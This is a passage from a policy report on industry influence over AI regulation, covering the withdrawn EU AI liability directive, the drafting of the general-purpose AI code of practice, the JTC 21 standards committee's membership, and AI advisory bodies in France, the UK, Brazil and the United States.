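| Product liability covers digital products | Not included | Software counts as a product | Taken up |
| Destroyed data can count as damage | Left to national law | Included, except for data used professionally | Taken up |
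| No legal personality for AI | None proposed | None | Taken up |

The EU mostly adopted the advice about manufacturers, often in a weaker form, and dropped the advice about operators. The changes for manufacturers matter for AI because, as Harta and Mazzone's *Product Liability* points out, lawyers had disagreed about whether software was a product. The revised law expressly includes AI systems. It also covers digital services that affect how a product works, such as navigation for a self-driving car, according to EPRS (2023), the European Parliament's research service.

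A passer-by hit by a factory robot would have gained little from the AI liability directive. If the robot's AI was high-risk, a court could have ordered the factory to hand over its records. If the factory refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duties. But if the sensors failed even though everyone had been careful, the factory would have owed nothing.

The new product liability rules help the passer-by more. The passer-by can sue the robot's manufacturer without proving carelessness, and a court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury. A robot driving out of its factory would probably count as such a malfunction. But the rules cover only products put on the market after 9 December 2026. And if the cause was poor maintenance by the factory, the passer-by would still have to prove that.

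### Companies without seats

The European Commission was unusually open about companies' objections when it explained why it left out the strictest advice. *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (European Commission, 2022) describes a public consultation with 233 responses. Consumer organisations, academic institutions and members of the public strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses thought it disproportionate. Businesses also gave "negative feedback" on making defendants disprove fault. The Commission chose presumptions that a defendant can rebut, calling them the "least interventionist tool", and postponed the decision on strict liability.

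Officials themselves feared that higher liability risks would hamper innovation. But the document is direct evidence that they heard companies' objections and settled on something closer to what companies wanted. The companies did not need seats on the expert group for that. Companies also did not oppose every new rule. In a 2020 survey that the Commission cites, 43 percent of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, and small companies were relatively open to making it easier for victims to prove their claims.

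Even the weakened directive failed. Parliament's internal market committee considered it "premature and unnecessary" and wanted the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement".

The announcement came after the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have played a part but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* also mentions pressure from large technology companies, and says the proposal's prospects in Europe had always been uncertain.

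Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). She had a point, because the proposal let each country keep its own definitions of fault and damage. But in 2022 the Commission had defended the same proposal as a way to prevent fragmentation, and withdrawing it left victims with 27 national systems.

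In April 2025, the consumer organisation BEUC, Mozilla and other groups asked the Commission to work on new liability rules (Kroet, *Commission should work on new AI Liability rules, civil society groups say*, 2025). Some lawmakers and governments also tried to save the old proposal (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025). The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

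Industry was less successful against the product liability reform. BusinessEurope, the home appliance makers' association APPLiA and other business groups called for a major rethink in October 2023, according to Insurance Europe's *Product Liability Directive* (2023). Parliament and the Council reached a deal less than two months later, and BusinessEurope responded that European industry had "serious concerns" about it. Legal tradition may partly explain why the two directives fared differently. The EU only needed to update a common product liability law that dated from 1985, whereas the AI liability directive would have changed how national courts handled fault, which governments have mostly kept under national control.

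### Other differences between the groups

The academics' advice fits the critics' prediction that a group with fewer industry seats will recommend stricter rules. But the Commission had asked the academics whether liability law needed changing, whereas the HLEG's first task was to write voluntary guidelines. Law professors who specialise in compensation for harm also share concepts and training, so they can agree on a detailed legal reform more easily than the HLEG's mix of engineers, lobbyists, philosophers and trade unionists could. A panel of company lawyers with the same training might have agreed just as easily, though probably on different rules.

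The subjects also differed. Liability rules determine who pays after an accident, while the AI Act mostly sets out what a company must do before it sells a product. Lawmakers can therefore treat one as a substitute for the other. The liability proposal had the worse timing, because the AI Act was already law and the political mood had turned towards cutting rules by the time the Commission gave up on the AI liability directive.

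The effect of the academics' seats is also hard to isolate because several of them kept advising in other roles. Ernst Karner and Bernhard Koch co-wrote a comparative law study that the Commission used for its 2022 proposal. Koch also co-led the team behind a model product liability directive, which was based on a first draft by Wendehorst. The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, approved the model directive in July 2022 (European Law Institute's *ELI Feedback on the EC Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive*). The academics were also not the only source of the reform. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) cites the academics' report alongside the Commission's own finding that victims struggled to prove complex cases.

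The academics' strict rules fared worse than the HLEG's milder advice, so the share of industry seats did not determine the final law. Most of the HLEG's requirements made it into the AI Act, while the academics' best-known proposal, strict liability for operators, was dropped. Companies had helped write the HLEG's requirements and may have had less reason to fight them later. The academics could write stricter advice without companies in their group, but companies had several years to object before any of it could become law.

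## Who writes the detailed rules: the code of practice and technical standards

The AI Act leaves some of its hardest questions to texts drafted by people outside the EU institutions. For example, it requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level but doesn't define that level. Harmonised standards are meant to answer such questions for high-risk systems, and a code of practice does so for general-purpose AI models. Companies helped prepare both.

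### Drafting the code of practice

The Commission published the code in July 2025, shortly before the rules for general-purpose models started to apply. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe it as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop technical standards. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

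Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission appointed them in September 2024. They chaired four working groups, on transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the process, and the Commission received 430 submissions, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*.

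Companies therefore had no seats among the authors, but those that make general-purpose models had better access to them than anyone else. They met the chairs and vice-chairs in workshops that other participants could not attend. A consumer organisation could comment on a draft, but it could not hear or answer what model providers told the chairs about it.

Parliament and the Council allowed for this arrangement in the Act, which lets the Commission's AI Office invite model providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code. Campaign groups, academics and other companies may "support the process".

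In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl published a study of the code's drafting, based partly on interviews with participants. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* quotes the study's main conclusion, that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". The two groups also accused large technology companies, particularly American ones, of lobbying the Commission to weaken the code.

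The separate workshops support the claim about structural advantages because they included no opponent who could contradict a company's claims. Krishna and Morgan's model suggests that officials learn more when an opponent can do so.

However, there are reasons to defend the process. Bengio and Nuria Oliver, another of the chairs, argued that the code would make mostly non-European companies follow some basic rules and reduce risks that these companies are "uniquely placed to address". A company is also unlikely to describe the weaknesses of an unreleased model in front of 1,000 people. That justifies private meetings about security, but not about copyright, where publishers know as much as model providers do. The Commission also did not give companies everything they wanted. When the code came out, Dawn reported that the Commission had pushed back against a delay that European technology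 firms and some large American ones wanted.

The Commission also hired outside firms to support the drafting, including the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the Ombudsman that the consultants had conflicts of interest. The concern was plausible because CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members when the HLEG was active. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two groups said the Commission had not responded to their concerns.

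It is unclear what came of the complaint. The 13 experts decided what went into the code, so the consultants could only have influenced it indirectly. But the experts had hundreds of submissions to review, and a firm that helps sort or summarise them can affect which ones the experts notice.

### What changed between the drafts

The table compares three provisions across the November 2024 draft, the March 2025 draft and the final code. The first two provisions apply only to models with systemic risk.

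| Provision | Drafts | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | November: six, including large-scale discrimination. March: four, with discrimination moved to an optional list | The same four: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Testing by outsiders | March: independent assessment before release, with exceptions | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |
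| Copyright in data sets obtained from others | March: reasonable efforts to find out about protected content | No such duty |

The shorter list of risks comes closest to what the critics feared. Discrimination was on the compulsory list when drafting began, and four months later it was optional. But the chairs could have made that change without influence from companies, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate.

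The final text also partly returned to the first draft. Under the code, signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four and consider fundamental rights when they do. A company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but it must always assess the risk of cyberattacks.

Companies lost ground on outside testing. The Act lets providers test their own models, as Microsoft had wanted, but signatories to the code agree to bring in independent evaluators. A company may do without them if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become a loophole because the company runs the search itself, but the code is still stricter than the Act.

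On copyright, dropping the duty to ask about other people's data sets helps companies that buy or download ready-made collections. But signatories must still exclude known piracy websites when they collect data from the web, and respect publishers' machine-readable refusals.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused. If the companies had got everything they asked for, Meta would presumably have signed too. The drafts show when a provision changed but not whose comment changed it, so it is unclear from them how much the workshops mattered.

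### The energy exemption

The code may fall short of the Act on energy data. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information about the energy their models consume, including during development. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman about the code's exemption for missing energy data. He argued that the exemption broke the Act and made the duty unenforceable.

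Lagodinsky had first asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) records. She asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code. Anjinho closed the inquiry in October with encouragement rather than an order, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

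The exemption gave Google and Meta back a little of what they had lost on environmental reporting, but no published account shows that they asked for it, and a company that rents its computing power may not have the figures. The Commission's view of its own powers is a larger problem. If officials can only accept or reject the whole code, a weak clause will stay in unless it is bad enough to justify rejecting everything else.

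### How a standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard starts when the Commission asks one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations to write it. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are national standards organisations such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has worked on AI since June 2021. Its experts write a draft, the public can comment on it, and the national organisations vote.

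The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect. The Commission states in its request that high-risk systems which conform to such a standard "are to be presumed" to meet the requirements the standard covers. For example, if a company that makes recruitment software followed a published standard on data quality, the authorities would have to assume that its data met the Act's demands unless they could show otherwise. Companies may use other methods, but then they have to prove compliance themselves.

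An undemanding standard would therefore make the law less demanding in practice. As a safeguard, the Commission can refuse to publish the reference to a standard after it is drafted. If the Commission does publish the reference, Parliament or a member state can also object, which can lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw it.

The EU has used this system since 1985, mostly to make products like toys and medical devices safe. *Bias baked in* cites the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observe that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to certify compliance with fundamental rights. An engineer can measure whether a toy catches fire at a given temperature, but deciding how much bias a hiring system may have is partly a political choice. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation ETUC asked whether such choices should be "in the hands of private stakeholders".

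### Counting JTC 21

Nobody has published a list of JTC 21's members with their employers. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others whom members had named in posts or who appeared in conference programmes and similar sources. It found 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
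| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together held 55 percent of the identified places. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, but most of those firms had only one. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the representatives.

The sample leaves out at least 57 of the committee's experts, since the Commission told the campaign group that more than 200 took part. If none of those missing worked for a company or consultancy, the share who did would fall from 55 percent to at most 39 percent. Consultants may well be easier to find on LinkedIn than civil servants, because they sell their expertise and membership of JTC 21 is good advertising. The campaigners, however, see no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

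JTC 21 did its own survey in spring 2025. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) says that 146 of the 195 people eligible to take part replied, and that the respondents may not be representative. The Commission says the survey shows that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. If all 49 people who did not reply worked for industry, these groups could make up as little as 38 percent of the whole committee.

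The survey seems to contradict both the LinkedIn count and the Commission's own earlier statement. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

The explanation may be that some consultants count as "independents". In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 65 of the 143 people worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If just seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, the non-industry side would have 72 people, a narrow majority. Some consultants may be independent of any company with a stake in the standards, but others may have Google as a client. Consultants don't have to publicly declare whom they represent, so outsiders can't tell which ones are independent.

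### Votes, money and several delegations

The experts vote only through their national organisations, so even an accurate headcount would be a poor guide to who wins the votes. Each organisation has its own AI committee, which agrees on a position for the national delegation to present. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), corporate interests hold 56 percent of the places on the French committee, 58 percent on the Dutch one and 50 percent on the British one. On the British committee, which still takes part despite Brexit, two of 89 members came from civil society.

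A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries making much the same point in a meeting, which looked like a consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from one company defend each other's comments on behalf of different countries.

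Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, so Microsoft did not control the three countries' votes, but its employees had the time to help shape those positions. An officer on one national committee said that about 20 people follow the work in practice and at most five write.

EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in standards work on behalf of small companies, consumers, workers and the environment, though none of them has a vote. The EU helps pay for their participation. The consumer organisation ANEC gets an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade union confederation ETUC gets €366,000.

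These organisations still have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. But committee chair Sebastian Hallensleben said that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit organisations, even when the non-profits "mobilise everything they can".

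### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, asking that the Commission apply rules similar to those for its expert groups. These rules would require the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients and ensure a better balance of interests.

Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September and sent the Commission 13 questions, set out in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produce or how. She thought this hard to reconcile with two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court found that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail, and in 2024 it confirmed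 that these standards form part of EU law.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but do not vote or write. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission had relied on the consultancy EY, which has people on JTC 21, to assess some earlier standards, but it decided to use its own staff for the AI standards.

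The Commission defended keeping the minutes secret by arguing that a draft has no legal effect, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing them. It also argued that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The legal argument is reasonable, since the 2024 judgment concerned finished standards. But a reader of the finished text can't see which stricter wording the experts rejected, or who opposed it. The Commission can't easily find out who opposed it either because, according to its reply, the committee's online platform shows which national organisation appointed each expert but not who employs them.

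The Commission's case against applying the expert group rules is weaker. It wrote that experts in its groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI companies, but that duty covers only members who sit in a personal capacity. Microsoft could still have joined openly as a company. The rules would not have guaranteed a balance either. They would mainly have let outsiders see who took part.

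Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for talks on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that measures so important to EU law need open procedures, and suggested how the Commission could encourage the standards organisations to provide them.

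The decision clears the Commission of mismanaging its own part, but it does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, and the suggestions are not binding. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standards, so the EU may soon have a chance to go further.

### Whether the authors weakened the standards

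The best-documented dispute concerns quality management, the internal procedures that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers. An expert who worked on both the international committee and the European one, JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed hard to use an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

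This would have been convenient for companies already using the standard. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, while the Act regulates products. "Risk" in the Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas in the standard it means risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh a danger to people's rights against its own profit.

A company employee did the drafting, but other experts and officials objected, and the European draft moved away from what the companies wanted. JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where the Act required, and the Commission ruled the original unsuitable for Article 17. The committee's separate draft on risk management covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

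Companies may have had more success with standards that drew less attention. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones. Six of the seven international standards with a named editor had an editor from a company. Many of the international texts contain recommendations where the Act needs requirements, which the same expert blamed on lobbying. If JTC 21 starts from such a text, its members have to argue for every requirement they want to add.

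Critics also object that standards tend to prescribe steps instead of results. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, warned that a company could carry out every prescribed check for bias and still sell a system that discriminates. Hallensleben agreed that this approach makes results harder to enforce. But standards organisations worked this way long before AI, and a committee of academics might also hesitate to write down how much discrimination is acceptable. Showing that companies are to blame would require an earlier, stricter draft and a record of who had it changed, and the confidentiality rules keep both from the public.

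The draft on quality management failed its vote in January 2026. Too few national organisations voted for it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. It also drew 1,288 comments. The result does not show that the draft was weak, because a country could have voted against it for requiring either too much or too little of companies.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were stalling because they preferred international standards. The standards were also late for other reasons, including the Commission's decision to request them before the Act was final and replace the request two years later. The delay helped to justify the AI omnibus, which postponed the high-risk requirements. If companies did stall, they may have gained more from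 that postponement than from any change to the standards' wording.

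## National groups compared

National governments have set up AI advisory groups with very different members, from a French committee on which one start-up held two seats to a Brazilian commission made up entirely of lawyers.

### France: the generative AI committee

At an employers' conference on 28 August 2023, Élisabeth Borne, then France's prime minister, promised a committee on generative AI, which she appointed three weeks later. *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (Hôtel de Matignon, 2023) lists its 15 members, who had six months to propose changes to the national AI strategy.

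Five members are listed with a company: Google, Meta, the French start-up Mistral, the software maker Dassault Systèmes and the sports retailer Decathlon. A sixth, Luc Julia, is listed only as an expert in generative AI, but he worked for Renault, which Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counts among the companies on the committee. Academics and researchers held five seats, including the two co-chairs: the economist Philippe Aghion, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Civil society held two seats, one for the trade union CFDT and one for a co-founder of the Open Government Partnership, which promotes transparency. The head of a government advisory council on digital policy also had a seat.

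The remaining member was Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral whom the announcement calls a consultant and former state secretary for digital affairs. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026) records a May hearing at which the chair of a parliamentary inquiry said that O had held shares in Mistral since April 2023 through his consulting firm and had advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the committee. Mistral, which had 22 employees, therefore had two of the 15 seats, although the announcement identified only Mensch's link to the company. Including O, industry held seven seats, or 47 percent, almost the same share as in the final HLEG.

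O's position was also disputed because of the limits on what he could do after leaving office. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that France's ethics authority barred him from lobbying former colleagues in the government and from owning shares in technology companies. If the ban was that broad, the committee gave him an official reason to meet people he was not supposed to lobby. In a later hearing at the Assemblée nationale, a deputy suggested that the authority might have been too permissive towards a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a French AI company and its lobbyist.

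### What the French committee advised

Bouverot told members of parliament that the committee heard more than 600 people and met every Friday (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). Its 25 recommendations were mostly about money, computing power and training. It wanted the state to invest €5 billion a year for five years. It also proposed a €10 billion fund, with €3 billion from the state and the rest from private investors, mainly large companies. Another recommendation was that researchers should no longer need prior authorisation to use health data.

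The companies on the committee did not get everything they wanted. Aghion complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing, and he wanted to extend the EU's Digital Markets Act to the whole AI supply chain. Google is unlikely to have welcomed that. He also praised open-source models because they make it easier for new companies to enter the market, which suited Mistral and Meta, since both released models that anyone could download.

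The committee delivered this advice too late to shape France's position on the AI Act. According to Sorbonne University's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), it handed its report to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the Act. Two weeks later, Bouverot told French lawmakers that the Act had been adopted and that the task now was to apply it as simply as possible. The government had made up its mind before the committee existed. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, had called Parliament's position "excessive" before August 2023, according to AI Business' *France*.

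### The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

Barrot was objecting to Parliament's plan, adopted in June 2023, to put binding duties on the makers of foundation models. In the autumn, negotiators discussed a tiered approach with stricter rules for the most powerful models, but France, Germany and Italy rejected it. Their joint paper of November asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first, so a company that broke a code once would not have been fined.

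Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that France, Germany and Italy had changed their positions under pressure from domestic AI companies. According to the firm, the Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties. The table compares the three governments' main demands, as described in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, with the final Act.

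| Demand of France, Germany and Italy | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| A code of conduct in place of legal duties | Refused: the duties are in the Act, and the code is one way to show compliance |
| Penalties only after repeated breaches of the code | Refused: a single breach of the Act can bring a fine, though only from August 2026, a year after the duties began |
| Technical sheets describing each model | Granted in another form: providers must document their models, mostly for authorities and business customers |
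| A European body to oversee AI and issue guidelines | Granted: the Commission's AI Office |

France lost the main argument, but the Act still required less of model makers than Parliament had wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that the negotiators dropped a check on fundamental rights, and that in early 2024 only GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, was above the computing threshold for the strictest duties. Mensch, the head of Mistral, called the final text "perfectly manageable". Macron was less satisfied, so he was probably doing more than repeating what the company had told him. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023) reports that French media took his criticism as an attack on Breton, the commissioner who had championed the law.

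The two Mistral members could have influenced the government without the committee. Mensch's company and another start-up, Dust, were invited to dinner with Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he could tell officials something one week and hear a matching decision announced at the highest level of the state the next. O, like the chairman of Airbus, helped to start the European companies' open letter against the model rules. In December 2023, the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the Act, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023).

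Corporate Europe Observatory contrasted the letter with a speech O gave in New York in 2022, while still in office, in which he said "we need more regulation". O told the inquiry under oath that his views had not changed "one iota". His defence is partly convincing. When he gave the speech, ChatGPT had not been released and the Commission's draft had no rules for such models. He told the inquiry that he objected to regulating a technology instead of its uses, and that he regretted the delay to the high-risk rules, even though his new company sells AI products for children's education. He also said the provisions he opposed appeared only in September 2023, but Parliament had adopted its rules for models in June, and AI Business quotes him attacking them before August.

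Germany took the same position as France without a committee like Borne's. The start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder joined the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the law should cover applications but not models, and the government adopted that argument. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had both lobbied their governments. Germany's earlier Data Ethics Commission, on which industry had few seats, had recommended strict rules, but a later government still resisted such rules.

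In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing justified the question, but the investment was small for a company that had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

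France kept pushing for changes to the AI Act after the committee had finished. *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the government wanted to separate the delay to the Act's deadlines from the other amendments, which would have left more time for deeper changes.

### United Kingdom: a council and a single adviser

The British government set up its AI Council in 2019, with the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub as chair. Its members came mainly from companies and universities, and included Chris Bishop of Microsoft Research, Marc Warner of the AI company Faculty and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. In its roadmap of January 2021, the council asked for a national AI strategy and more investment in research and skills. The government published a strategy that September. In a white paper in March 2023, the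 government proposed no new AI law and said existing regulators would apply five general principles to the industries they already supervised. It closed the council later that year.

An adviser's employer is a poor guide to what he will recommend. In June 2023 Warner, who ran an AI company, told the BBC that governments might eventually have to ban the most powerful general AI systems, which was much stricter than anything in the white paper.

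After the change of government in July 2024, ministers asked one person, Matt Clifford, to write a plan for AI. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies and invests in them. His AI Opportunities Action Plan came out in January 2025 with 50 recommendations, including more public computing power, special zones for data centres and looser copyright rules for companies that train AI. The government said it would take all 50 forward and made him the prime minister's adviser on AI. He left the post in the summer of 2025.

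Clifford's investments raised the same problem as Snabe's shares did in Brussels. Advisers whom British ministers appoint directly generally have to declare their interests and agree on how to handle conflicts, but they can keep their investments. They can stay out of a decision about one company, but it is much harder to stay out of a plan that would help almost every AI start-up in the country when their job is to work on that plan.

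Still, Clifford's advice did not decide the law. Ministers proposed a copyright exception for AI training in December 2024, a month before his plan appeared. The House of Lords and many artists resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 passed without the exception. The government had promised in July 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. Clifford's task was to find opportunities, so his plan is weak evidence about who caused that delay. The new American administration's hostility to AI regulation gave ministers another reason to wait. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

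### Brazil: a commission of lawyers

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed a light AI bill in 2021 that mostly listed principles. When the bill reached the Senate, its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of 18 jurists to write a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes wrote its report. No company, trade union or consumer organisation had a seat of its own, though companies and campaign groups could speak at the commission's hearings. Critics complained that the commission lacked racial and regional diversity and that all its members were lawyers. These complaints were serious for a group advising on discrimination by algorithms, but they were not about industry's share of the seats.

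The commission delivered its draft in December 2022. The draft would have banned some uses of AI, set detailed duties for high-risk systems, and given people the right to an explanation of automated decisions and the right to challenge them. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable for the harm those systems caused, much as the academics in the EU's liability group had recommended for some technology. Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

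Industry won its concessions later, when senators revised the text. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 no longer listed social media's content-selection algorithms as high-risk. Existing consumer and civil law would govern liability instead of the commission's special rule. But technology companies lost on copyright, because the Senate kept a duty to pay for copyrighted works used to train AI. The bill then went back to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee in 2025 but had not voted by the end of that year.

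As with the EU liability group, a panel without industry seats wrote a strict text and companies weakened it afterwards. The Senate's version still kept the bans and the rights of affected people, and the Chamber's 2021 bill had contained nothing comparable. But Pacheco's choice of lawyers implied that he already wanted a detailed law, since engineers and investors would have been an odd choice to draft one.

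### United States: balance required by law

American law has required balanced advisory groups for much longer than the AI Act has. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that advise the president or federal agencies. Each committee must have a charter, announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and make its documents available. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the tasks it performs. The law also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. The Commission's 2016 rules do not mention the risk of inappropriate influence by the appointing officials.

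But the law does not define balance, and judges disagree about whether they can enforce it. In 1989, consumer advocates challenged a food safety committee on which companies were well represented and consumer groups were not. They lost on appeal, and each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. One thought the committee was balanced enough, another thought courts had no standard by which to judge, and the third would have let the case go ahead. An extreme case turned out differently in 2020, when a federal judge ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement.

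Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Members of Congress chose 12 of its 15 commissioners, and the defence and commerce departments chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Four of the 15 commissioners (27 percent) worked for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Industry's share rises to 40 percent if Schmidt and the venture capitalist Gilman Louie are included. No consumer or civil rights organisation had a seat.

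The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued in 2019 because the commission worked in private and would not release its records. The government first argued that the commission was not a federal agency and so did not have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December 2019. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so the commission did not have to open its meetings. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission was both. It began to meet in public, but it had already worked in private for more than a year. The lawsuit was about secrecy, so the court did not decide whether the commission's membership was balanced.

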